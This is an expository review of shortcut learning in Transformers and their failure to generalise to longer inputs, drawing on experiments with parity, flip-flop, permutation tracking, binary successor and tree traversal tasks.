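# Shortcut learning in Transformers and its failure on longer problems

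## What counts as a shortcut and what length generalisation tests

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system fits its training task with a simpler rule than the intended one. The simpler rule gives right answers on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary test does not expose it. In Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, the problem often appears when the inputs get larger. A network can solve nearly every problem of the sizes used in training and fail on somewhat larger ones.

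Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, give an example from reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a supplied passage. The question asks when a Scholastic magazine came out. To answer it as intended, a reader has to connect "come out" with "begun" and see that "Scholastic journal", "Scholastic magazine" and "one-page journal" all refer to the same publication. But the passage contains only one time expression, September 1876, so a model that has merely associated "when" with dates will also answer correctly.

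A model's score doesn't show how it reached its answers. It could answer a question correctly by picking the only date in the passage, but that rule can't choose between two dates. Lai and colleagues therefore count a model as having learned shortcuts only if it correctly answers most of the questions that a shortcut can solve and does worse on those that need the intended skill.

### Rules that rely on a correlation

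In the standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout accurately, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes and ignored what they looked like.

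At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules. Such a test is called in-distribution because its cases come from the same source, in the same way, as the training cases. An out-of-distribution test draws its cases differently, for example by moving the shapes around. A statistical shortcut is a rule that relies on a correlation in the training data and gives wrong answers where that correlation doesn't hold.

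Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on the intended purpose. The location rule describes the training pictures well, and it counts as wrong only because people wanted a rule based on shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and they ask that a good out-of-distribution test have a well-defined intended solution. Arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks suit this requirement unusually well, because nobody disputes what the sum of two forty-digit numbers should be.

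*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same ambiguity in medical imaging, genomics and language processing. One training procedure can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in use. When the data do not determine which rule a network learns, the choice depends partly on the architecture. In the star-and-moon case, a convolutional network could not have learned to rely on location, because it applies the same filter at every place in the picture.

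### How a Transformer computes

A Transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many arithmetic experiments, single digits. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. The original model, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, alternates between two operations.

The operation that gave the paper its title, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions open to it, turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights:

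Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns scores into weights. Equal weights give the mean of the values. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, attention in effect copies that position's value.

After attention comes a feedforward network, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights everywhere. It can use information from other positions only if attention has already brought it in. One round of attention and MLP makes a layer, and the original model stacked six layers in each of its two halves. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so an input of ten tokens and an input of a thousand pass through the same few layers.

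An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so the network needs a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths to the token vectors. Learned position vectors worked equally well in their tests, but the team preferred the waves because they hoped these would let the model extrapolate to sequences longer than those in training.

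A recurrent network, the older design, does something quite different. It keeps a hidden state h and applies one and the same update g for every incoming symbol u:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t)

A recurrent network processes a sequence of T symbols in T successive updates, and the Transformer's designers wanted to avoid this slowness. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) explain an advantage of the slower design in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. A recurrent network carries forward only its hidden state, so it must update that state as each symbol arrives, and it can reuse the step it learns at any length. A Transformer has the whole context available and can recompute the answer from all of it at once. In their experiments on tracking a changing state, Transformers learned a separate solution for each sequence length, with little or nothing shared between them.

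Transformers can regain some step-by-step computation by writing out their work. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Show Your Work* that a model answering in one pass has a fixed amount of computation, however hard the problem is. They trained models to write intermediate steps into a scratchpad before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2, 5 and the carry give 8 with no further carry, and then 86. Each written token becomes input for the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. "Chain of thought" is another name for the same idea. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses the contrasting term "implicit reasoning" for reasoning whose steps, if there are any, take place in the hidden vectors and are not written out.

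### Rules that save steps

The word "shortcut" also has a second, neutral meaning in this literature. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies semiautomata. A semiautomaton is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. One of the simplest examples is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It has two states, and a one switches between them while a zero changes nothing.

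A recurrent network can run a semiautomaton directly, with one update per symbol. A Transformer could do the same for T symbols with T layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it reproduces the computation at every length T with depth o(T), meaning that depth divided by T goes to zero as T grows. A lookup table of all possible inputs would satisfy this definition, so they concentrate on solutions whose width also stays moderate.

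A network that takes fewer sequential steps than there are input symbols can still compute the exact answer. Each input symbol is a function from states to states, and functions can be composed in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. The network can therefore combine neighbouring symbols into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, which takes seven rounds for a string of 100 symbols instead of 100 updates. Liu and colleagues prove that every semiautomaton has a solution like this, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the string's length, T. Parity needs only one layer. Attention with equal weights gives the proportion of ones so far, which together with the position gives their number, and the MLP then works out whether that number is odd.

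Both senses of "shortcut" apply to that last step. An MLP trained on examples with at most 20 ones may have learned only a lookup table for the counts 0 to 20. Liu and colleagues write that a partially learned computational shortcut can be a statistical one. Counting the ones and then taking the remainder is an exact method, but how well a trained network carries it out depends on which counts the training data covered. Their parity networks did lose accuracy on counts that were rare in training.

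### What a longer test can separate

Length generalisation means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, test it with a setup that many experiments share. They assign each problem a length, train on problems up to a threshold L, and test on problems both below and above it. In most of their tasks, L is 20, test lengths run up to 40, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the true one exactly.

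"Length" can mean several things. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the number of state changes between the start and the answer. In parity, this is the number of ones, which can differ between strings of the same length. The criterion for success also varies. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and requires that it not rise on sequences longer than those in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues warn that perplexity does not always track performance on actual tasks, so a model might succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

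Testing on longer inputs can distinguish rules that agree on every training example. For parity, one rule flips a state each time it reads a one, while another counts the ones and looks the count up in a table that stops at 20. The two rules agree on all 2,097,150 bit strings of length 1 to 20, so training on every one of those strings would still leave it open which rule the network had learned. A string with 21 ones distinguishes them because the table has no entry for that count. This is the sense in which *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) describes length generalisation as a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern.

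A length generalisation test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only if the two give different answers on longer inputs. The date-picking rule would still work on a longer passage that contains a single date, and a computational shortcut that is exact at every length should pass, as the step-by-step method does. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a network computes one step at a time.

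Models rarely pass length generalisation tests at much greater lengths. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), they do not reliably generalise to inputs many times longer than their training inputs, even with careful tuning of positional encodings and training.

### Other reasons for failing on longer input

A model that fails on longer inputs has not necessarily learnt a shortcut. Making an input longer changes several things at once, and some of those changes would cause errors even in a network that had learnt the right rule. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), for instance, infers directly from poor length generalisation that the model has not learnt the algorithm. That may often be true, but the inference does not rule out these other causes.

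Positions are the obvious case. A network with learned position vectors, trained on 20 tokens, has no vector for position 21. Sine-wave encodings do supply one, but the later layers were never trained on it. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained Transformers on ten tasks, changing only the positional encoding. Nearly all did well at the trained lengths. At longer lengths, the sine-wave models did poorly, and models with no positional encoding ranked best. Those models still get some information about order because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) reports large gains from a new encoding, designed on the view that unfamiliar positions cause the failure.

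Unfamiliar positions explain only part of the failure on longer problems. Liu and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training so that the network met every position it would face in the test. Accuracy on longer strings improved but remained imperfect. Anil and colleagues padded their parity problems with dummy tokens, so that the total length never changed and the bit needed next always lay at the same distance. This also helped, but considerable failures remained. Anil and colleagues mostly blame distractors, the additional tokens among which attention has to find the relevant one. Whether to call this a shortcut is partly a matter of taste, because the written procedure is correct and the network fails at fetching the inputs.

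A network can also fail on longer problems because it has too few layers. Suppose it combines symbols in pairs as described above, with one round per layer. Six layers can then handle 64 symbols, but the network fails at 65, even though its method is sound and doesn't rely on a misleading correlation in the data. Training on longer strings can help distinguish this failure from a rule fitted too narrowly to short inputs, because it can repair the rule but cannot add layers.

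Accuracy can also fall with length because errors accumulate, even if the model's rule never changes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without error in about 82% of cases, and 100 steps in about 37%. Anil and colleagues found a nearly constant error rate per step in a large model fine-tuned with a few worked examples in each prompt. In models fine-tuned on scratchpads without such examples, the error rate per step jumped once the input exceeded the training lengths. Such a jump is much stronger evidence of a rule tied to the training data than a gradual decline in accuracy, though unseen positions could also cause it.

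The number of training steps can also affect how well a model handles longer contexts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on long contexts with the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights) peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then deteriorated. Without weight decay, the peak came later and was higher, but performance still declined afterwards. The proposed explanation is overfitting to the training length, which resembles a shortcut, except that the same model trained on the same data looks better or worse depending on when training stops.

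Recurrent networks can also fail on longer inputs, even though they reuse the same step throughout. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* attributes these failures to "unexplored states", which are hidden states that the model never reached in training but can reach on a long input. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that recurrent models failed on longer sequences when they had to write out all the intermediate results after reading the whole input, probably because a single hidden state could not hold enough of the input.

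Researchers have used five methods to tell these causes apart, because falling accuracy alone does not distinguish them. They train small networks on tasks whose correct rule they know, examine the insides of trained networks to find the rule they learned, and test deployed models on increasingly large problems. They also prove theorems about what Transformers can represent and learn, and run experiments that change one suspected cause while holding the others fixed.

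## Training on automata: parity, permutations and one-bit memory

Semiautomata suit controlled training because a computer can generate unlimited examples, each labeled with the correct state after every symbol. After developing their theory of computational shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained Transformers on 19 semiautomata. Seven are counters that wrap around after 2 to 8 steps, the smallest of which is parity. The others include two or three parity bits tracked at once, the rotations and reflections of a triangle or a square, permutations of four or five objects, nested brackets, and a walker on a short line with a wall at each end.

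The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 1 and 16 layers. Each network read strings of 100 random symbols and had to give the automaton's state after every symbol. Training used at most a few million freshly drawn strings out of more than 10³⁰ possible ones, so a network could not succeed by memorising whole strings.

For each of the 19 semiautomata, the best of 20 runs at a sufficient depth predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new strings of length 100. The deepest network had only 16 layers, so none of them could have processed 100 symbols by updating the state one symbol per layer, which means they had learned computational shortcuts of some kind.

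One layer was enough for the walker on four cells, while permutations of five objects took 13. Two layers were enough for parity, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that this is the minimum for Transformers. Liu and colleagues' theory has a one-layer solution, but it needs an MLP that grows with the length of the string.

The best runs flatter the method, though. This table gives the percentage of correct states for the best run and, after the stroke, for the median run:

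| Task | 4 layers | 10 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on nine cells | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 100 / 80.9 | 100 / 94.5 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Three parity bits at once | 97.9 / 60.7 | 100 / 59.0 | 80.6 / 48.4 |
| Permutations of five objects | 19.7 / 16.5 | 94.8 / 59.0 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Some runs lost accuracy as training continued, and with three parity bits the deepest networks did worse than shallower ones. The depth a network needs to learn a task therefore depends on how easily training finds a solution as well as how many layers the solution requires. The group of even permutations of four objects took 10 layers to pass 99% accuracy, but the group of even permutations of five objects, which is larger and contains the first, took only 7. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger group is easier to learn because each of its labels carries more information.

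The scoring is also lenient. It counts each state separately, so a network that gets one state wrong in every string of 100 still scores 99%.

### Counting the ones and looking up the answer

Those results all come from strings drawn in the same way as the training strings. Liu and colleagues also trained parity networks on strings of 40 fair bits and tested them on strings drawn differently. In one test, they kept the length at 40 and varied only the probability of a one, from 5% to 95%. The Transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as that probability moved away from 50%. An LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network) made no errors at any setting.

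Changing the mix of zeros and ones while keeping the length fixed is a better test for a shortcut than lengthening the string, because it adds no new positions and no extra tokens to attend to. The change makes no difference to a rule that flips a state at each 1.

Changing the probability of a one makes a great difference to a rule that counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd. Odd and even numbers alternate, so the MLP has no trend to extend and has to learn an answer for each count. In 40 fair bits the number of ones averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and 99.9% of strings contain between 10 and 30. A string with 36 or more ones occurs about once in 11 million draws. Liu and colleagues' training runs drew between 600,000 and 5 million strings, depending on the task, so a network would probably never see one. But when the probability of a one is 90%, about 63%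 of the test strings contain at least 36.

The same difficulty exists at the original length of 100, where the count averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Liu and colleagues expect a network to make mistakes on counts far from 50 even at this length, which may explain some of the few errors in the successful runs.

The problem gets worse on longer strings, because a network trained on 40 bits has never had to handle a count of 41. In tests on strings of up to 128 symbols, the Transformer's accuracy fell sharply past the training length on both parity and nested brackets, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. This drop is harder to interpret than the one at length 40, because the longer strings introduced new positions as well as new counts.

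To check the counting explanation more directly, Liu and colleagues sorted the results by the number of ones, again at length 40. As they had predicted, accuracy declined as the count moved away from 20. But it declined more on the low side than on the high side, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the explanation. The network outputs a state after every symbol, so nearly every training string takes it through a count of 5 on the way to 20. A lookup table that depended only on the count should therefore have been very reliable at 5 and very unreliable at 35.

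Their explanation is that the network also learned a correlation between count and position. In training, a count of 5 usually occurs around position 10 and hardly ever at position 40. Randomly shifting the positions during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

The explanation is also plausible because attention passes the MLP the proportion of ones, which is 0.5 for 5 ones in 10 symbols and 0.125 for 5 in 40. The MLP has to turn both proportions into the same count, but training includes very few examples with 5 ones in 40 symbols.

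All of this evidence comes from accuracy alone. Liu and colleagues did not look inside the parity networks for the count. They examined attention in networks trained on the walker, where the theory suggests adding up the moves since the walker last touched a wall. In a four-layer network, some attention in the first layer was spread evenly, as a sum requires, and heads in the last layer (attention operations that run side by side) picked out the latest visit to a wall. Even so, the team does not claim that its trained networks carry out the procedures in its proofs.

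*ALTA* (2024), which presents a compiler that turns short programs into Transformer weights, offers some independent support for the counting account. One of its programs computes parity by adding up the ones with a single attention head and taking the remainder in the MLP. Transformers trained on parity in the ordinary way generalised much like Transformers trained to imitate that program's intermediate steps. Both failed on strings with more ones than they had seen in training, and both had some success on strings that were longer but did not have more ones.

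*ALTA* found the pattern that the count-then-look-up account predicts. If unfamiliar positions were the main problem, models should fail on longer strings even when those strings contain few ones. The count-then-look-up account is still inferred from behaviour, but *ALTA* supports it with a second set of experiments and a sharper comparison.

Transformers don't have to count. When Liu and colleagues had one write out each state and biased its attention towards recent tokens, it stayed accurate on both unusual counts and longer strings.

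Transformers also depended more than the LSTM on full supervision. Liu and colleagues hid a random portion of the correct states during training on strings of length 100. The LSTM performed well however many states were hidden. The Transformers did too on parity, but their accuracy on permutations of five objects fell considerably as more states were hidden.

### Remembering one bit

Parity might be an unusually bad case, because the network has to combine every symbol in the string. The flip-flop task is much less demanding. In a follow-up paper, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, the same team (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) trains networks on strings that alternate instructions with bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" is followed by a random bit that has no effect, and "read" must be followed by the last bit written. After write 0, ignore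 1, ignore 0, read, the answer is 0.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks problems whose updates overwrite a value, like the flip-flop, below problems such as parity, where the new value depends on the old one. Permutations of five objects fall only in the unrestricted class at the top.

Liu and colleagues show that a two-layer Transformer can in principle solve the flip-flop by attending to the latest write and copying its bit.

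The training strings were 512 tokens long, which makes 256 pairs of an instruction and a bit. Apart from the fixed write at the start and read at the end, 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. The test strings had the same length but a different mix:

- Sparse strings had 98% ignores, so the bit to recall could lie hundreds of tokens back. The test set contained 353,875 reads.
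- Dense strings had only 10% ignores, so writes and reads followed each other closely. The test set contained 345,781 reads.

All of these strings could have occurred in training, though many would have been extremely rare. The tests therefore measure how a network handles unlikely strings of a length it was trained on.

The standard Transformer had 6 layers and 19 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times. In their main experiments, the final error rate was zero on 26,508 reads from new strings of the same kind as the training strings, except in a few runs that had not converged. Errors persisted on both sparse and dense strings, although most answers on sparse strings were right. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and it fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next within a single run.

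The LSTM made no errors on these tests in any of 100 runs. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of the Transformer's size, and it trained for 500 steps, compared with 10,000 for the Transformer.

These results expose an unreliable rule in the Transformers without showing what the rule is.

Liu and colleagues reject the idea that the errors are fully explained by the networks using only the last few dozen tokens, which are usually enough in training. This would explain errors on sparse strings, but not on dense strings, where the latest write is close by. It would also leave the networks guessing when the latest write is very distant, but the Transformers did clearly better than chance in those cases.

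They suggest instead that attention fails at the retrieval itself, either by spreading too thinly over a long sequence or by concentrating on the wrong token. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers a related theoretical reason, which is that ordinary attention with fixed precision cannot single out the most recent write.

Some small networks did make the confident kind of mistake. In a simplified flip-flop task, a network with one layer and one attention head attended to an early write instead of the later one. Another network, trained on strings of 500 symbols, received a string of 834 with two writes near the beginning. The earlier positions attended to the correct write, but attention drifted, and the last positions attended to recent tokens with no information about the stored bit.

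These are clear examples of failed retrieval in very small networks. They don't show that the 6-layer networks failed in the same way, since those networks spread the computation over many heads, with attention patterns that are much harder to interpret.

When Liu and colleagues trained the same 6-layer network on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings, it made errors far less often, and 6 of 25 runs made none that the tests could detect. The errors at this length therefore do not come from a limit on what Transformers can represent. Across a search of 10,625 models, other changes, such as regularisation, reduced the errors but did not reliably remove them.

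So training on the original mixture usually produces a solution that is good enough for that mixture, even though better ones exist. It is reasonable to call this solution a statistical shortcut, but in a looser sense than for parity, where researchers can identify the rule that fails.

The team also gave existing language models the task as a story in which Alice switches a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. The models ranged from GPT-2 to one with 20 billion parameters, and each saw a short worked example before giving the state of the light. The larger models did better, but all became less accurate as the story got longer. Nobody had trained these models on the task, so unfamiliarity with the format may have contributed to the errors.

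### Composing permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to give the order of a set of objects, such as a row of cups, after each in a series of shuffles (permutations). They used sets of three and five objects, and then examined how the models did the task. In their main experiments, they started with the 160-million-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, and trained it on 900,000 sequences of 100 permutations each.

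They considered four possible procedures. A model could apply the permutations one after another, one per layer. With three objects it could also compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length. They found no evidence of either method. Every model they analysed in detail resembled one of two other procedures:

- The associative procedure is the logarithmic shortcut that Liu and colleagues described in 2022: a model combines neighbouring permutations in groups that double in size. After layer l, the hidden vector at each position represents the combined effect of the last 2ˡ permutations. Seven such rounds cover 128 of them.
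- In the parity-associative procedure, a model first works out whether the overall permutation is even or odd, and then fills in the rest by combining groups. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce. The result of the whole sequence is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, so this early step is the parity task again.

Knowing the parity eliminates half of the possible orders, so with three objects it leaves three of the six. In the parity-associative models, a probe (a small classifier trained on the hidden vectors) assigned the correct order a probability of about one third from roughly the second layer on. This is the probability expected if the hidden vectors encode the parity and nothing else about the order.

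A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore also changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model again, and copied hidden vectors from the original run into the new one to see which restored the original answer. In both types of model, the stretch of early positions that no longer mattered grew roughly exponentially with depth, as grouping by pairs predicts. In the parity-associative models, copying vectors in the middle layers restored part of the answer but gave it the wrong parity.

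They also found attention heads in the parity-associative models that concentrated on odd permutations. With three objects, the head that showed this most clearly attended significantly more to odd than to even permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in an associative model did so at more than 3% of lengths.

This evidence comes much closer to showing a mechanism than anything available for the 2022 parity networks. Still, Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary for each procedure but do not prove that a model uses it, and that the real mechanisms are probably messier.

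Both types of model were perfectly accurate up to some length close to the training length, then lost accuracy steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy first fell below 98% for the exact order and for its parity. The two lengths were the same in the associative models, but in the parity-associative models the parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the exact order did. The associative models also generalised better overall.

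The parity step is a heuristic, but the computation of the remaining information fails first. Li and colleagues suspect that the models do this computation by memorisation or some other brittle method.

In an extra experiment, the team trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, the first 50 and finally all 100. All five handled 25 perfectly. When training moved to 50, the models that became associative could already extend what they had learned, unlike those that became parity-associative.

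The procedure a model learned depended partly on chance, and two training runs that differed only in the order of the data sometimes learned different ones. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each procedure. Pythia models tended to learn the associative procedure if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from scratch. Training a model to predict parity first led it to learn the parity-associative procedure.

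The steep fall in the associative models needs a separate explanation, because grouping permutations is a correct method at any length if there are enough layers. A model trained on 100 permutations needs seven rounds and would not learn an eighth from its training. It could then run out of rounds at 128 permutations even if it had unused layers. The hidden vectors at later positions are also unfamiliar to the model, and the experiments do not separate these two possible causes.

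### Later experiments on longer sequences

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) comes close to repeating the 2022 comparison at greater lengths. It is a preprint that promotes a different method and uses Transformers and an LSTM as baselines, so its results may not show the best these models can do. It counts a string as wrong if any state in it is wrong.

On permutations of five objects, Transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of strings right at length 40, which was within the training range. These networks were probably too shallow or too hard to train, since the best six-layer network in the 2022 experiments got only 28.4% of individual states right on this task. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts. The results on smaller groups of permutations are more relevant. Beyond the training length, the Transformers got at most 0.3% of strings completely right, while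 the LSTM still got every string right.

On five objects, the LSTM got 99.9% of strings right at length 40 and 85.8% at length 1,000. If its error rate per step had stayed constant, it would have got about 97.5% right at length 1,000, so accumulated errors explain only part of the decline. The perfect LSTM scores from 2022 came from strings of at most 128 symbols, so they don't guarantee perfect accuracy on longer strings.

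A looped Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, lies between the two designs. Running the loop once per symbol raised its share of correct strings at length 40 to 68.2%, but it got none right at length 1,000.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from state-tracking experiments. Recurrence considerably extended the range of lengths that models could handle, provided that the operations and positions were suitably represented. Making ordinary Transformers larger did not help as much. On much longer sequences, though, performance still approached chance.

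Small changes to the automaton can affect length generalisation as much as changes to the network. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares the task of recognising strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with the similar-looking task of recognising strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalised to longer strings much better on one task than on the other, a difference that earlier theories did not predict.

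## Training on recursive functions: binary successor and tree traversal

A semiautomaton has a fixed number of states, however long its input is. Many functions in programming need more memory than that, because they work on nested data and have to return to unfinished work. A function is structurally recursive if it calls itself on smaller parts of its input until it reaches a part small enough to answer directly (the base case). In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to imitate two such functions from examples of inputs and outputs, one that adds 1 to a binary number and one that lists the contents of a tree. The team then tried to work out which rules the networks had learned and whether those rules explained the networks' mistakes.

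### Adding one to a binary number

The function that adds 1, called the successor function, has three cases:

- If the number is 1, the answer is 10.
- If the number ends in 0, change that 0 to a 1 and keep everything else.
- If the number has more than one digit and ends in 1, change that 1 to a 0 and apply the function to the digits before it.

To find the successor of 1011 (eleven), the function starts at the last digit. That digit is 1, so the function changes it to 0 and calls itself on the remaining digits, 101. These also end in 1, so it changes that 1 to 0 and calls itself on 10. This ends in 0, so the function changes the 0 to 1 and stops. The result is 11 followed by the two 0s, or 1100 (twelve). The function ran three times, and the number of runs is the recursion depth.

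Zhang and colleagues used networks with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one symbol at a time. Each half had two layers, with two attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers. The training numbers ranged from 1 to 131,072 in the largest experiment. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. They also added random amounts of padding before the numbers, which makes unfamiliar positions a less likely cause of failure on longer numbers.

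Some networks were trained on numbers in their natural order and others on numbers with the digits reversed. The order matters because a decoder cannot go back and change what it has written. If the last digit comes first, the decoder can turn the final run of ones into zeros as it reaches them, as the successor function does. In natural order, it has to determine in advance where that run begins.

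### The rule learned in natural order

The natural-order networks learned a non-recursive rule. A network finds the last 0 in the number and the position where the answer should end. It copies the digits before that 0, replaces the 0 with a 1, and fills the remaining positions with 0s. For 1011, it copies the first 1, writes a 1 and adds two 0s, which gives 1100.

This works for every number that contains a 0. But 111 has no 0 to replace, and the correct answer, 1000, is one digit longer than the input. The position just before the run of ones is in the padding in front of the number. The network starts its answer with the team's special symbol for a leading 1, then stops one zero short and outputs 100.

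The training data included 111, so a network could have memorised that answer. Longer all-ones numbers that were missing from the training data are more informative. The natural-order networks failed on all-ones numbers every time.

Recursion depth alone doesn't explain this failure. The function runs three times on each of 111 and 1011, but only 1011 contains the 0 that the learned rule depends on. All-ones numbers are also rare. There is only one of each length, and just 17 among the first 131,072 numbers, so a rule that gets them wrong adds almost nothing to a network's training loss.

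### How the team recovered the rule

The first clue was that one attention head in the last decoder layer began attending to the last digit before the zeros and kept attending to it until the end of the output. Zhang and colleagues call this a recursion head, although the procedure it helps carry out isn't recursive.

Attention patterns show only correlations, so the team also interfered with the decoder while it was generating the answer. When they changed digits it had already generated, the network could still complete the rest of the answer. When they moved the position signal of the digit before the run to a random place, the network continued with a 1 followed by 0s. When they tampered with the position signal near the end, it stopped immediately. The network relied much more on positions than on the digits it had generated.

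The paper's best-known claim is that its analysis correctly predicts 91% of failure cases. This means that 91% of the failures, in networks trained at the higher of two learning rates, were answers with one 0 too few, the error that the recovered rule explains. The figure doesn't measure predictions made in advance on new inputs, and the team based its explanation of the missing 0 partly on failures it had already observed. The more convincing result is that the rule identifies a class of inputs, the all-ones numbers, and the network got every one of them wrong.

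The team also looked for traces of real recursion in the hidden vectors. They averaged the encoder's output over each number and trained a probe to tell whether adding 1 to that number required a recursive call. The probe was right in only 51% to 66% of test cases. This is weak evidence against recursion, because a network that adds 1 correctly must encode how the number ends, and the averaging may have hidden that information.

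### Reverse order, learning rate and rare cases

With the digits reversed, the networks learned a different rule. They write 0s until they reach the position of the answer's first 1, write that 1, and then copy the remaining digits. For example, 1011 becomes 1101 when reversed, and the rule turns it into 0011, which is 1100 read backwards.

In these networks, the recursion head attends to 1s that the decoder has already written. To test whether such a 1 triggers the copying, Zhang and colleagues replaced one of the earlier 0s with a 1. In about 93% of cases, the network switched to copying and made no mistakes in the rest. All-ones numbers are difficult for this rule too, because the only 1 in the correct answer is the leading 1, which has its own symbol. The reverse-order networks also tended to fail at the greatest recursion depths, but the problem was worse in natural order.

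The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, affected what the natural-order networks learned. They developed a recursion head at the higher rate but not at a much lower one, where they also followed the recovered rule less reliably on longer numbers. When the recursion depth of the training examples was capped at three, the low-rate networks still got nearly all their training examples right, but their test accuracy fell more steeply than that of the high-rate networks. For the reverse-order networks, the cap did little harm at either rate.

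In their follow-up paper, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the failures by duplicating the all-ones numbers and another rare class, such as 10111, in the training data. This greatly improved accuracy on the rare numbers and hardly affected the others. Network size was therefore not the main obstacle. The original natural-order rule fits the definition of a statistical shortcut because it relies on the number containing a 0, as nearly every training number does.

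However, the follow-up points out that nobody could have known which numbers to duplicate without first working out the rule the network had learned.

The team also trained networks with one or two layers to carry out a single step of the function and mark where the next step should begin. These networks were almost perfect, even on sequences up to 20 symbols longer than those in training. Each step is easy to learn, but the networks trained on complete answers had learned a rule that avoids the steps.

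### Listing the contents of a tree

A binary tree has a value at the top and up to two smaller trees below it, on the left and right. A preorder traversal lists the top value first, then the left subtree, then the right. An inorder traversal lists the left subtree, then the top value, then the right subtree. If the tree has *a* at the top, *c* on the left and *t* on the right, preorder gives *a, c, t* and inorder gives *c, a, t*. Both functions call themselves once for each subtree. Inorder can list the top value only after it has finished the whole left subtree, however large it is.

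The networks for tree traversal had the same number of layers and heads, but their vectors were twice as wide. They were trained on 20,000 random trees of depth five or six and tested on 1,000 new trees of the same depths. They learned preorder traversal but failed completely at inorder traversal.

The preorder result depends on the input format. Each tree was a bracketed sequence with every value placed before its subtrees, so the values were already in preorder. The network only had to copy them and leave out the brackets and empty-place markers. Its attention was consistent with this, since it focused on the values and skipped the other symbols. This method involves no recursion, but it gives the right answer for a tree of any depth, so it isn't a statistical shortcut.

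The networks failed at inorder traversal even though the test trees were no deeper than the training trees. They had not learned the task, so this failure isn't an example of shortcut learning that breaks down on deeper trees. Larger networks might do better, because accuracy on the tree tasks rose in the follow-up when Zhang and colleagues added layers, width or attention heads.

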